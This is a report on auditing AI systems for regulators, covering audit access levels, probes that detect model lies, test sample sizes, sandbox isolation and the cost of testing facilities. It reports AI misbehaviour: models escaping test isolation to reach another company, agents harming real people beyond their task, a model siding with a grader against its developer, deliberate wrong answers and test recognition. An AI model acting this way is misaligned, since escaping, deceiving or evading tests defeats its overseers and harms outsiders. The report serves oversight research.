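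MINT Research reports one of Apollo's experiments on intermediate versions of a model from an OpenAI training run. In a scenario about breaking a promise, an early version sided with the grader against the developer's wishes 40 per cent of the time, and a late version did so 87 per cent of the time. The experiment shows that behaviour can change a lot during training, but not that training can hide bad behaviour. The bad behaviour was more common in the later version, and this run had no safety training that might have hidden it.

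The agreed scope of the outside investigation into OpenAI's escaped agents excluded how their behaviour had arisen during training. An enclave could have protected intermediate versions of the model while investigators tested them. It would have been less help with the company's records, because it wouldn't show whether any had been left out.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues borrow methods from company mergers for examining records and conducting interviews. Before a merger, a buyer may need to study the seller's secrets without gaining an unfair advantage if the deal falls through. The two companies keep the sensitive material in an isolated place, called a clean room, and set up a clean team, whose members may see the material but stay out of decisions where having seen it would create a conflict of interest. A regulator could do this now, with locked-down laptops,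 confidentiality agreements and penalties for leaks. This would require more trust in people than an enclave does, but people can read minutes and ask follow-up questions.

Brundage and colleagues proposed their four levels of assurance in January 2026. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | Main access | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Black-box access to several versions, word probabilities, power to switch off filters, some documents | Any deliberate concealment, and abilities that are hard to bring out |
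| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some internals, samples of training logs, safety documents, staff interviews | Problems in systems they did not sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Hardware checks, tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections by several teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

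They recommend the first level for all developers of advanced models and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January they expected the second level to become practical by mid-2026. They thought the third might be ready in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. The Gemini trial tested only one useful part of a first-level audit, a private set of questions.

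Most of the extra cost comes from examining the whole company as well as one model. Brundage and colleagues warn that a favourable report on a company's best-known product can mislead if the company also runs a riskier model with wider permissions internally. A model can also become more dangerous when the company gives it a new tool or loosens a filter. Brundage and colleagues therefore want an audit's conclusions to expire when the system changes materially. Otherwise, the lender could pass an audit in March, rewrite the loan agent's instructions in April, and keep showing customers the certificate.

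They also propose that an auditor who is refused access without a good reason should draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do. This would help where the law gives the auditor no power to require access.

### How much access is enough

Goyal and colleagues offer a way to answer developers who ask why an auditor needs so much access. They train a small neural network, called a probe, to carry out an audit. They vary how much of the model the probe can see, how many queries it gets, and the probe's size, which stands in for computing power. They run every combination 64 times and draw curves through the combinations that perform equally well. Where a curve shows that more queries can make up for less access, the auditor and the developer can negotiate a trade between the two.

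In the fairness audits, a larger probe reduced the error in the estimated gap between groups by 0.02 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

Detecting a dishonest developer was harder. The probe's score was how often it ranked a randomly chosen faked response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the probe was given only the model's yes-or-no decision, it scored about 0.5 however much data it had. Each further layer of access added between almost nothing and 0.08. The average score with full access was about 0.69, including runs with very little data. That is much better than guessing but too unreliable to justify accusing a company of fraud.

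The third experiment used four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers took the models' conversations from Liars' Bench, an existing dataset that labels each reply as honest or a lie. They chose conversations in which the instructions either asked for the truth or told the model to deceive, and trained a probe to tell the difference:

| What the probe had | Score |
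|---|---|
| 3,000 conversations, no hidden layers | 0.90 |
| 100 conversations, one hidden layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 conversations, one hidden layer | 0.98 |

A hidden layer is one of the stages of computation between a model's input and its output. Access to the layer nearest the output helped more than a thirtyfold increase in data, while each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. A regulator could use this result when negotiating with a developer, who might agree to reveal one layer's activity even if they would never hand over the weights.

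The probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were missing from their training data. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, in which a model deliberately picks a wrong answer when a user states a harmful purpose, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. Extra data often made this worse, probably because the probes learned details specific to the lies they were trained on. A regulator doesn't know in advance how a model will lie, so 0.67 is a better guide than 0.99 to the score it could expect.

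These findings complicate the 2024 argument but do not overturn it. Goyal and colleagues tested only three kinds of audit, two of them on tiny classifiers, and they cite an exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data discovered a hidden objective that a team with black-box access missed. Their general advice is sensible: a law on audits should specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose.

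### Why 3,000 clean runs are not many

The amount of data matters most when a failure is rare. Suppose the regulator wants to know how often the loan agent sends money to the wrong account. It runs the agent n times on independent test applications and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest failure rate compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence. For small p, this rate is close to 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is about 3.

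To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the regulator therefore needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. The table assumes that each run takes ten minutes and that a machine handles one application at a time.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Time on one machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 2 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 7 months |

By the same rule, even if all 250 prescription renewals that doctors must review in Utah were correct, the review could rule out only error rates above about 1.2 per cent.

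A lender that handles 100,000 applications a year could still make up to 100 such mistakes at a rate of 1 in 1,000. If the regulator had planned from the start to tolerate one failure, it would need about 4,700 runs. If it wanted the same assurance for each of five groups of applicants, it would need 15,000 clean runs, and it would have to start again after any major update to the agent.

Using more machines would finish the runs sooner, but the total computing time would stay the same. With 21 copies of the agent, the regulator could finish 3,000 runs in a day. If each copy needed 13 GPUs, the regulator would need 273 GPUs. It could need far fewer, because real servers can work on many applications at once. An agent that works on long tasks could require far more. At eight hours a task, 3,000 runs would take 1,000 days on one machine.

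Better access can sometimes replace these runs. Bucknall and colleagues note that testers who can see a model's word probabilities don't have to repeat a question many times to learn how often the model gives each answer. Suppose a model approves the same application 60 per cent of the time. A tester who sees only the decisions needs about 2,400 runs to estimate that figure with a standard error of 1 percentage point. If the model gives its decision in a single word, a tester who sees the probabilities can read the figure from one run. This works less well for an agent that takes dozens of steps before it decides.

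The 3/n rule also holds only if the test applications resemble real ones. Fraudsters will look for a strange phrase that makes the agent pay out, and 3,000 ordinary applications may not contain it. A tester with access to the model's gradients can search for such a phrase directly, which Casper and colleagues give as one of the main reasons for white-box access.

A developer could also grant generous access but limit how often testers may use it. At 100 runs a day, a 3,000-run test would take a month, and the lender might change the agent before the test ended. A regulator should therefore settle the number of runs, and who pays for the computing, in the agreement that grants access.

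## Engineering analyses of isolation, realism and record-keeping

A secure enclave hides the model's weights and the test questions. It is not designed to stop an agent from doing harm during a test, and it cannot make the test resemble real use. Engineers working on these problems have so far produced more designs than trials. Their most useful contribution is a careful account of what anyone can conclude from a test in an artificial setting.

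### What a test result supports

*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) defines a sandbox as a complete experiment that includes the system under test, its surroundings, a boundary around them, instruments that record what happens, some way to intervene, and the records that remain afterwards. The researchers work at Fujitsu and write mainly about robots, vehicles and industrial machinery, but one of their four worked examples is a software agent much like the loan agent.

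They distinguish five types of sandbox, which can overlap:

- A simulation lets testers vary conditions safely. It misleads people who assume that the real world will behave in the same way.
- A digital twin is a model of a particular machine or process, updated with data from the real one. The data link can give attackers a way in.
- A security range is a closed setting for staging attacks. It gives false comfort if the staged attacks are too weak.
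- A regulatory sandbox adds legal supervision. People may mistake taking part for a technical check.
- An agent-based environment gives a software agent websites, tools and accounts to work with. It often leaves out the consequences that real accounts would have.

Singh and colleagues then list fifteen things to assess. Five are basic: how closely the test reproduces the system's surroundings, how freely testers can vary conditions, how much they can observe, how well they can limit harm, and whether someone else could repeat the experiment. Seven more, including timing, network behaviour and whether results in the test match results outside it, matter most for machinery. The last three are whether there were enough runs, whether outsiders can inspect the materials, and whether there are records of approvals and risks.

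Each gets a grade of strong, moderate, weak or absent for a particular claim. The claim as a whole can then rate no higher than its weakest necessary support:

L(D) = min e(d), over every d in Rel(D)

D is the claim, Rel(D) is the set of things it depends on, and e(d) is the grade for each of them.

Their software example uses WebArena, a set of imitation websites, and ToolSandbox, a set of simulated tools. Suppose an agent does well there and its developer claims it is safe to use with real accounts. The testers kept full records, but they did not test irreversible actions or malicious instructions hidden in the material the agent reads.

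| What the claim depends on | Grade |
|---|---|
| Seeing what the agent did | Strong |
| Repeating the test | Strong |
| Testing against attacks | Weak |
| Matching the consequences of real use | Weak |
| Limiting what the agent can do with real accounts | Absent |

The claim rates as absent, and ten times as many test runs would not change the rating. The same results support the narrower claim that the agent can complete these tasks with these simulated tools.

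The rule is useful because it stops a tester from averaging away a serious gap. Its weakness is that someone has to choose what a claim depends on, and a developer who leaves real accounts off the list gets a better grade. Singh and colleagues forbid dropping an item because its grade is inconvenient, but someone has to enforce that. They assigned the grades by their own judgment and ran no new experiments. They acknowledge that even strong grades throughout would not prove that a system is safe.

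### The evidence that standards and laws require

Singh and colleagues also matched standards and laws to the records that a sandbox should produce. Many of the standards are for cars or factories. These are the ones closest to an audit of the loan agent:

| Standard or law | Records expected |
|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework, US guidance | List of risks, measurement plan, test reports, monitoring results, who is responsible for what |
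| ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation | AI policy, scope, sandbox procedure, internal audits and management reviews |
| ISO/IEC 23894, on AI risk | Risks found, how the firm will treat them, and what risk remains |
| IEC 62443, on industrial cybersecurity | Map of network zones and the links between them, reasons for the chosen security level, test reports |
| US guidance on software supply chains | List of every software component, signatures, record of how the software was built |
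| EU AI Act | Sandbox plan, technical documentation, conformity assessment, exit report, plan for monitoring after launch |

This is the researchers' own reading, and whether a row applies depends on the system and the legal decision. Most of the records describe how an organisation managed the test, so a lender could produce every document in the table for an agent that nobody had tested properly. Singh and colleagues found no standard format for comparing a system's results in testing and in real use, the comparison a regulator would most want to see.

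### Threats to the test itself

A test can go wrong because the system escapes or because somebody corrupts the evidence. Singh and colleagues name ten classes of threat, shown here with examples from the loan audit:

| Threat | What could happen |
|---|---|
| The system under test misbehaves | The agent hides unsafe behaviour or uses its tools to get out |
| Outside attackers | Thieves steal the weights or disrupt the test |
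| Other users of the same computers | Another firm's software reads the lender's data |
| Insiders | An employee deletes failed runs from the report |
| Compromised components | A software package from a supplier alters the results |
| Attacks on links to physical equipment | No close equivalent; in a factory, false readings or unsafe commands |
| Attacks on sensors | No close equivalent; in a car, a camera or laser sensor sees something false |
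| Gaming of the test | The lender tunes the agent to questions that have leaked |
| Careless handling of data | A published log contains applicants' names |
| Over-reading of the result | The lender's board treats an exit report as proof of safety |

The weakest-link rule makes some forgeries harder. Suppose the regulator's claim depends on isolation and realism, and both deserve a weak grade. An insider who forges only the isolation records gains nothing, because the weak grade for realism still keeps the claim's grade weak. The insider would have to forge the records for both, or persuade the regulator that realism doesn't matter.

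A written security plan is poor evidence that the security worked. Singh and colleagues want a record showing that each control was active during the test. For a rule that blocks outgoing connections, the record could be a log of test connections that the rule blocked while the agent was running.

### Isolation after the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, models under test at OpenAI left their isolated environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face, as Booth (2026) reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a hacking test in which agents took sustained action against real people, beyond anything their task called for. Unlike OpenAI, whose isolation failed, AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access to make the test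 realistic, since a real attacker would have it.

Both organisations have since changed how they test, and their changes suggest four rules for anyone building a testing environment.

The environment should have no internet connection by default, and its operators should have to justify each exception. AISI has tightened its controls on internet access, and OpenAI has disconnected more of its risky work from the internet. Booth points out that nuclear plants often go further and physically isolate systems from the internet. A regulator could do the same for the loan agent only if the underlying model ran inside the environment, but the lender normally accesses that model over the internet.

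Protection should come in independent layers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes controls designed so that one compromised component does not by itself give access to the internet. If two layers each fail independently once in 100 attempts, both fail together once in 10,000. If they rely on the same password, both may fail together once in 100. Even one in 10,000 is optimistic for an agent that searches for weaknesses, because its attempts are not random. Singh and colleagues give an example of a shared failure, in which a software stop command waits in the same blocked queue as the commands it should stop.

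People or software should monitor tests as they run. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company closely monitored agents on its internal coding platform but by default did not monitor models under evaluation. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring, using automated detectors that pass suspicious activity to more thorough automated investigators. It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to confirm a false alarm or pause the activity, so a dangerous run could continue for about an hour after detection. The loan agent can send money in seconds, so a regulator would also need software that blocks forbidden payments automatically. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the activity it monitors, though the figure varies widely.

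The operator should also have a duty to notify the regulator and anyone the system may have harmed. But according to Booth, the laws in California and New York require disclosure only when an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require reports of a short list of events, and only when they happen outside structured testing, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The bill's sponsors cited the Hugging Face incident when they introduced it, but that incident happened during a test, so the reporting duty would apparently not have covered it. The draft predates the disclosure of the incident, which may explain the gap. A regulator can write a stricter duty into the terms of each test without waiting for a new law.

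Adding these protections late interrupts training and testing. OpenAI paused one form of training on its latest models for two weeks, and in mid-August many tasks involving its model Astra were still on hold until more secure environments were ready. AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after several of its teams had worked on security with support from the National Cyber Security Centre.

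### The developer's premises or the regulator's

Testing on the developer's premises puts the test questions at risk, while testing in the regulator's own facility puts the model's weights at risk. The developer's premises have engineers at hand who know the system, and some firms in health care and finance can't let customer records leave their control. But there the developer also runs the computers that produce the logs and decides when to stop a test that is going badly. It might stop too early if it faces an embarrassing result, or too late if it faces a deadline.

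A regulator that tests models in its own facility can record everything itself, and its staff gain experience they would not get from reading a developer's report. But it has to pay for computers powerful enough to run the model, and those computers may sit idle between audits.

The incidents do not settle the matter, because one happened at a leading developer and the other at one of the most experienced government testers. A small regulator that built its own facility would probably do worse than either. It would do better to test on the developer's computers or in a rented enclave, if it receives its own copy of the logs as the test runs and can stop the test without asking permission. It should also have outside specialists try to break the isolation beforehand. A dedicated facility makes more sense for a national body that tests many advanced models a year, especially if its test questions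 are state secrets.

### Why a safe test can mispredict real behaviour

Isolating an AI system from outside connections and replacing real records makes a test safer but less realistic. *The reality gap*, an article by the economics consultancy Oxera, illustrates the problem using online marketplaces. A marketplace's ranking software interacts constantly with advertising auctions, changing prices and customers' reactions, so nobody can simply copy it onto a separate computer. Privacy law pushes firms towards synthetic or aggregated data, which can hide the behaviour the regulator is looking for.

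The same could happen with loans. Suppose the agent treats two ethnic groups equally on average but often refuses self-employed applicants from one of them. Synthetic records might have the right share of self-employed people and the right share of each group, but too few self-employed people from the affected group, so the agent would pass.

An artificial test lacks people who adapt to the agent, such as applicants who learn which answers get a loan and fraudsters who share tricks that work. Singh and colleagues warn that human operators may mask a system's failures. If an underwriter checks every loan in a trial, a low error rate may reflect the underwriter's skill, so the records should keep the agent's decisions separate from the underwriter's corrections.

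A model may also behave differently if it suspects it is being tested, and this may be getting harder to detect. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes pre-deployment testing that indicates several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

### Measuring the gap

Oxera proposes measuring how far a test departs from reality instead of trying to build a perfect copy. Analysts identify the factors that best predict the system's decisions in live use and in the test, then compare the two. In a hypothetical example, a regulator suspects that a marketplace favours its own products. Marketplace ownership of a product has an importance score of 0.35 in live rankings but only 0.05 in the test. The test is evidently missing something, so the regulator should not rely on it to clear the company.

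Oxera's proposal would work for auditing the loan agent after launch, when the lender has a year of real decisions to compare with, but it can't help before then. It could also miss rare failures, because the factors that drive ordinary decisions might match perfectly even if the agent mishandled one application in 1,000. Oxera sells economic advice, so it stands to gain from a statistical solution, but the proposal is sensible and much cheaper than a full replica.

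Singh and colleagues describe another method, used in robotics. Researchers run several control programs on the same tasks in simulation and in reality, and check whether the programs rank in the same order in both. A regulator could do this with three versions of the loan agent. If the version that made the fewest mistakes in the artificial test made the most in a small live trial, the artificial test would be a poor guide.

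Replaying real applications should make a test harder for a model to detect, though the model may still detect oddities in the credit agency's replies. None of these remedies fully addresses the problem of a model that behaves well only when it detects signs that it may be monitored.

### The trade-off in the loan test

Suppose every loan is for £5,000. The regulator could test the agent in four ways, from the most isolated to the most realistic:

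| Test | What the regulator learns | What is at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Invented applications, fixed replies and no outside connections | Whether the agent treats matching applicants alike | Very little outside the test |
| Replica of the bank and credit agency | How the agent copes with delays, errors and repeated requests | Outside systems, if the isolation fails |
| Copies of live applications, with the agent's decisions ignored | How it handles the real mix of applicants | Applicants' privacy |
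| 200 real loans | How it behaves with real customers and payments | Up to £1 million, and harm to anyone it treats wrongly |

The live trial is the most realistic, but 200 loans without a mistake would rule out only error rates above about 1.5 per cent. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 loans without a mistake, which would put £15 million through an unproven agent. The regulator could put 3,000 applications through the replica without risking that money, but the results would be reliable only to the extent that the replica behaves like the live system.

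A reasonable plan would use both the replica and a live trial. The regulator would run the 3,000 applications in the replica and then allow 200 real loans in batches of 20, checking each batch before starting the next. No more than £100,000 would be at risk between checks. If the live trial produced a kind of mistake that had not appeared in the replica, the regulator would improve the replica and begin again.

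Separate software that the agent cannot alter should enforce the £5,000 payment limit. Singh and colleagues point out that such a safeguard changes what the tester has to prove. The regulator can show that no payment can exceed the limit by testing the limiting software and the payment system, without predicting the model's behaviour. Whether the agent lends fairly still depends on the model.

### Tests that nobody can compare

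Suppose two authorities test similar loan agents. One reports that approval rates for two groups differ by 8 percentage points, and the other reports that one group's approval rate is 0.875 times the other's. Both authorities could have found rates of 64 and 56 per cent, but a reader with only the two reports could not tell whether they had.

*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a general problem. Developers have produced a growing number of tests without common standards, so testers spend a lot of effort finding them, installing them and combining their results. Some of the same researchers have since built an open-source system to help, which assembles a set of tests for each project and stores all the results in one format (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator*).

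A project goes through these steps:

1. The user fills in a form about the AI system, its sector and the people it affects.
2. A language model turns the answers into a standard profile, which the user can correct. It has sometimes named the wrong sector or described affected groups too vaguely.
3. The technical tester chooses tests from a catalogue, in consultation with the firm. The authority can insist on a minimum set.
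4. The user decides which results each participant may see and what goes into each report.
5. The software sets up the testing environment, runs the tests and converts the results to the common format.
6. It produces a report that the authority can attach to its exit report.

The third step lets the firm avoid tests it expects to fail. The Configurator records the selection and includes it in the report, so an authority with enough expertise can see which tests the firm left out.

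### The 11 requirements

Buscemi and colleagues derived 11 requirements from Articles 57 and 58 of the AI Act, from consultations with authorities and other European bodies, and from their own work as testers in a pilot. They then linked each requirement to the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

| Requirement | Linked articles | Derived partly from Articles 57 and 58? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests chosen to suit each case | 9, 15 | Yes |
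| Compatibility with outside tools | 10, 13, 15 | Yes |
| Separate views of the results for different specialists | 11, 13, 14 | No |
| Open-source core | 11, 13 | No |
| Plug-ins | 15 | Yes |
| Ability to run on the firm's own premises | 15 | No |
| Access rights that depend on a person's role | 10, 15 | Yes |
| Automatic reports | 11, 12 | Yes |
| Log that reveals tampering | 12, 15 | Yes |
| Common data format and lasting storage | 10, 12 | Yes |
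| Cybersecurity | 10, 15 | Yes |

The links to Articles 9 to 15 are weaker than they appear, because those articles cover what providers must do about their own high-risk systems. An authority would not break them by using sandbox software without plug-ins. The list is better understood as an experienced team's view of what would help.

The cybersecurity requirement protects the testing software and its data from intruders, but no requirement covers keeping the AI system from getting out, so an authority could meet all 11 requirements and still have nowhere safe to test an agent. The list also doesn't specify how closely a test should resemble real use.

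### Plug-ins and logs

Each test in the Configurator is a plug-in, a separate piece of software that connects to it in a standard way. The plug-in's developer must write the connecting code, convert the results to the common format, supply a report template, and document the test. An authority can then add a test for credit decisions, for example, without rewriting the rest of the Configurator. By the time of publication, Buscemi and colleagues had integrated 10 plug-ins, covering language models and more traditional machine learning. They have not shown that the format suits other kinds of system.

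The log uses hashes, the short fingerprints that also let users check the software in an enclave. It combines the hashes of all its entries into a single hash, and anyone with a published copy of that hash can detect a later change to any entry. The method can't show whether an entry was true when it was recorded, or whether someone ran a test outside the system and never recorded it.

Buscemi and colleagues used parts of the Configurator in a pilot run by the EU-funded project EUSAIR. The pilot tested an Italian start-up's assistant, which helps organisations write data protection assessments in three languages. The testers used a public set of attacks designed to make a model ignore its safety rules, and a test they wrote for the assistant's own task. Some of the attacks worked, so the start-up added safeguards, and the assistant did better in a second round of testing. EUSAIR attached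 the resulting report to its exit report.

The pilot is good evidence that the common format and the reports are useful in practice. It is weaker evidence for the safeguards, because the start-up knew which attacks to expect in the second round. The pilot also left out much of the Configurator. The testers ran both tests outside it and imported the results, did not use the form that produces the system's profile, and generated no tamper-evident logs.

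### AI Verify and the researchers' own scores

AI Verify, from Singapore's government, combines automated tests with checks on how a company governs its AI. Buscemi and colleagues consider it the existing tool closest in purpose to their own, because it also lets users choose tests and generates reports. They found no documented way to import results from any other tool into its format, so they give it no credit for compatibility with outside tools. They make the same criticism of COMPL-AI, which translates the AI Act into 18 technical requirements and 27 tests for language models.

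The developers also scored their own tool against requirements they had written, so its good score is unsurprising. They acknowledge that the pilot partly tested three of the 11 requirements (compatibility with outside tools, separate views and automatic reports) and did not test five others. The remaining three, which cover logs, storage and cybersecurity, depend heavily on the computers where the software is installed.

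In a fairer comparison, an authority would use both tools on the same system, record how long each took, and count how many deliberately planted faults each found. Singapore's developers might also have written a different list, with more weight on the governance checks in which AI Verify specialises.

### Approvals and logs as evidence

In *Engineering a Governance-Aware AI Sandbox*, Waseem, Hasan and colleagues (2026) treat approvals and activity logs as part of the evidence, alongside test results, because the results mean little without a record of what the testers had permission to do. Their prototype, built at Tampere University in Finland with advice from three companies, checks each user's permissions before passing on a request and logs security-related actions.

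In the loan audit, an approval might allow testers to use 5,000 past applications for one month to look for discrimination. If the lender later complained that the testers had used the records for something else, the regulator could compare the approval with the log. It could also find out who had allowed a connection to the internet, and when.

The prototype is at an early stage. Waseem and colleagues tried forbidden actions by hand and the software refused them, but they had no comprehensive set of automated tests. The software only simulates the allocation of computing power, so users can approve a request for a processor that does not exist. They also found that the development and deployed versions kept different kinds of logs, which is an easy mistake to make and could ruin an audit.

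The companies seemed to care more about clear records and approvals than about advanced AI features. This finding comes from a few interviews and meetings, but the preference makes sense for firms deciding whether to trust a shared platform with their data. Waseem and colleagues also stress that their software is not in itself a regulatory sandbox.

### Which technical requirements engineers have met

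In this table, "demonstrated" means someone has done it in a real test, even on a small scale. "Designed only" means a detailed proposal or partly working software exists. "Unsolved" means nobody has shown a reliable method.

| Requirement for auditing the loan agent | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Keep both the weights and the questions secret | Demonstrated | Outsiders tested a small Gemini model in an enclave |
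| Do the same for the largest models | Designed only | Engineers still need to extend the protection across many processors |
| Confirm that the tested model is the one in service | Unsolved | Researchers have suggested statistical signatures |
| Hold an agent that tries to get out | Unsolved | OpenAI has strengthened its isolation since July, but has not shown that it would hold a more capable model |
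| Monitor tests as they run | Demonstrated | OpenAI and AISI do this, though a response at OpenAI may take an hour |
| Measure the gap between the test and real use | Designed only | Oxera gives an invented example for marketplaces |
| Prevent a model from recognising a test | Unsolved | Replaying real cases may help |
| Combine results from different tools | Demonstrated | The Configurator did this with two tests of one assistant |
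| Run the whole assessment on the firm's premises | Designed only | The Configurator's pilot did not exercise this |
| Keep a tamper-evident log of the whole test | Designed only | The Configurator logs two of its components, and the pilot produced no logs |
| Let an outsider repeat the test | Designed only | The Configurator saves the settings of each run, but the pilot did not use that part |

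## Economic models and past programmes for paying before demand exists

A company could in principle build technology that does not yet exist, such as a testing environment that contains an agent trying to escape. But a regulator may want such an environment only after an incident, and a supplier that waits for the order will deliver too late. Governments have faced the same problem with vaccines and military technology and have tried several ways of paying suppliers before a market exists.

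### Why suppliers hold back

The few potential buyers of a secure testing environment are regulators, a handful of government institutes and the largest AI developers, so losing one customer could put the provider out of business.

The supplier also can't tell whether the law will require anyone to use its product. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes this as a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. The change helped suppliers, but a policy that changed so quickly could be reversed. The EU postponed its deadline for national sandboxes by a year, nine days before it was due.

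Many of the benefits of a sandbox go to people who don't pay for it. Suppose five regulators would each gain £12 million from a sandbox that costs £40 million. Together they would gain £60 million, but none would pay £40 million alone, and each would rather the others paid. The FCA had this problem when companies liked its plan for a shared digital sandbox but nobody built it.

The last problem is the buyer's bargaining power. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, describe it for vaccines that mainly benefit poor countries. Before a firm builds a factory, it can refuse a low offer. Afterwards, it can't recover the construction cost, so it will accept any price that covers its running costs. Economists call this hold-up, and a firm that expects it builds too little capacity or none.

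The same three economists calculate how much firms underbuild in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (2020). If a unit of capacity costs κ a year and a firm expects to win a share β of the gains in bargaining, the firm builds as if each unit cost κ/β. A firm that expects half the gains therefore builds as if capacity cost twice as much as it does.

### What a guarantee would cost

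Suppose the £40 million environment has a 30 per cent chance of finding customers. The supplier earns £100 million after running costs if they come, and otherwise nothing. Its expected earnings are 0.3 × £100 million, or £30 million, which is less than the cost of building the environment, so it does not build it.

A government could promise to pay the supplier an amount G if demand never comes. In millions of pounds, the supplier breaks even when

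0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × G = 40

which makes G about £14.3 million. The government has a 70 per cent chance of having to pay, so the expected public cost is £10 million, exactly the supplier's shortfall. A grant of £10 million at the start would cost the same on average, but a supplier could take the grant and never finish. The guarantee pays only for an environment that exists.

The result depends heavily on the chance of demand:

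| Chance of demand | Supplier's expected earnings | Guarantee needed | Expected public cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £10 million | £33.3 million | £30 million |
| 20% | £20 million | £25 million | £20 million |
| 30% | £30 million | £14.3 million | £10 million |
| 40% | £40 million | None | None |

A government that intends to require audits could save money by saying so early and firmly. If the announcement raised the chance of demand from 30 to 40 per cent, the supplier would not need a guarantee.

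Public buyers don't save anything by bargaining hard later if the supplier expects it. Suppose the only customers are public bodies, and the supplier thinks they will push its earnings down from £100 million to £60 million. Its expected earnings fall to £18 million, and the guarantee has to rise to £31.4 million. On average, the public saves £12 million on the price but pays £12 million more on the guarantee.

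The calculation assumes that the supplier cares only about its average return. Even with the £14.3 million guarantee, the supplier has a 70 per cent chance of losing £25.7 million. That could bankrupt a start-up, so a small firm would probably want a larger guarantee. If the supplier lost the whole guarantee as soon as it found one customer, it might turn away a £5 million contract, so the government should instead promise to top up the supplier's earnings to £14.3 million.

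None of this shows that the environment is worth building. If it is useful only when demand comes, and the chance of that is 30 per cent, it must then be worth at least £133 million to society to justify its £40 million cost.

### When to build before the need is clear

A government that expects to need a testing facility eventually must decide whether to build it now or wait. Let K be the building cost, r the yearly interest rate, d the share of the facility that goes out of date each year, q the yearly chance of an urgent need, and L the loss the facility would avoid.

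Building now instead of next year costs an extra rK in interest and dK in equipment that needs replacing sooner. In return, the facility is there if the need arises during the year, which is worth qL on average. The government should therefore build now if

qL > (r + d)K

With K at £100 million, r at 4 per cent and d at 30 per cent, having the facility a year early costs £34 million. If q is 10 per cent, L must exceed £340 million.

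L covers only the loss the facility would prevent. If an incident would do £2 billion of damage and the facility had a one in five chance of preventing it, L would be £400 million, which is barely enough.

Fast progress in AI raises q because more capable systems make an emergency more likely in any given year. It also raises d because these systems outgrow the computers a regulator bought to test their predecessors. The enclave in the Gemini trial ran on one processor, while the largest models already need many.

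| Case | d | q | L must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 30% | 10% | £340 million |
| Equipment dates twice as fast | 60% | 10% | £640 million |
| Urgent need twice as likely | 30% | 20% | £170 million |
| Both | 60% | 20% | £320 million |

When both double, the threshold hardly moves, so the speed of AI progress is by itself a weak argument either for building now or for holding off because anything built will become obsolete. The decision depends on which of the two rises faster.

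The parts of a facility also age at different speeds. Suppose half of the £100 million goes on a secure building, which loses 5 per cent of its value a year, and half on computers, which lose 55 per cent. The average loss is still 30 per cent. But having the building a year early costs only £4.5 million, so this is worth doing if L exceeds £45 million, provided the government could get computers quickly in an emergency. That is a good reason to start with whatever takes longest to build and lasts longest.

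The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes roughly this order. It calls for a much larger version of CAISI, the US Commerce Department centre that tests advanced AI models. The enlarged centre would begin planning at once for a core facility with no outside connections, secure enough to resist other governments' spies, and would run less sensitive tests on the Department of Energy's computers. The memo estimates that the centre would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run.

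The formula leaves out running costs, which matter a lot here. Adding them to the yearly cost, with the same r, d and q, gives thresholds of about $1.2 billion for the cheapest version and $2.5 billion for the most expensive. These are probably too high, because much of the running budget would pay for routine testing and research that is useful even without an emergency, and buildings do not lose 30 per cent of their value in a year.

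In the memo's plan, construction of the secure core does not start until 12 to 18 months into the programme. A facility that a government orders today will protect nobody for at least a year, so q should be the chance of an urgent need in the year the facility opens. If the danger is growing, that chance is higher than today's.

Nobody knows q or L precisely, but the formula is still useful because anyone who uses it to argue for waiting or building has to say what they believe about both.

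By the same arithmetic, a private supplier that had finished a £40 million environment in time for the EU's original August 2026 deadline would have lost up to £13.6 million in interest and obsolescence while it waited another year for customers after the rules changed.

### Radical Optionality

Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, make a broader case for building government capacity before anyone needs it. They start from five assumptions:

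- AI that transforms society is a real possibility within about ten years.
- Its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, especially with sensible governance.
- How and when it will arrive, and how best to govern it, are very uncertain.
- It will eventually need some governance, because it has military as well as civilian uses.
- Institutions able to govern it well take a long time to build.

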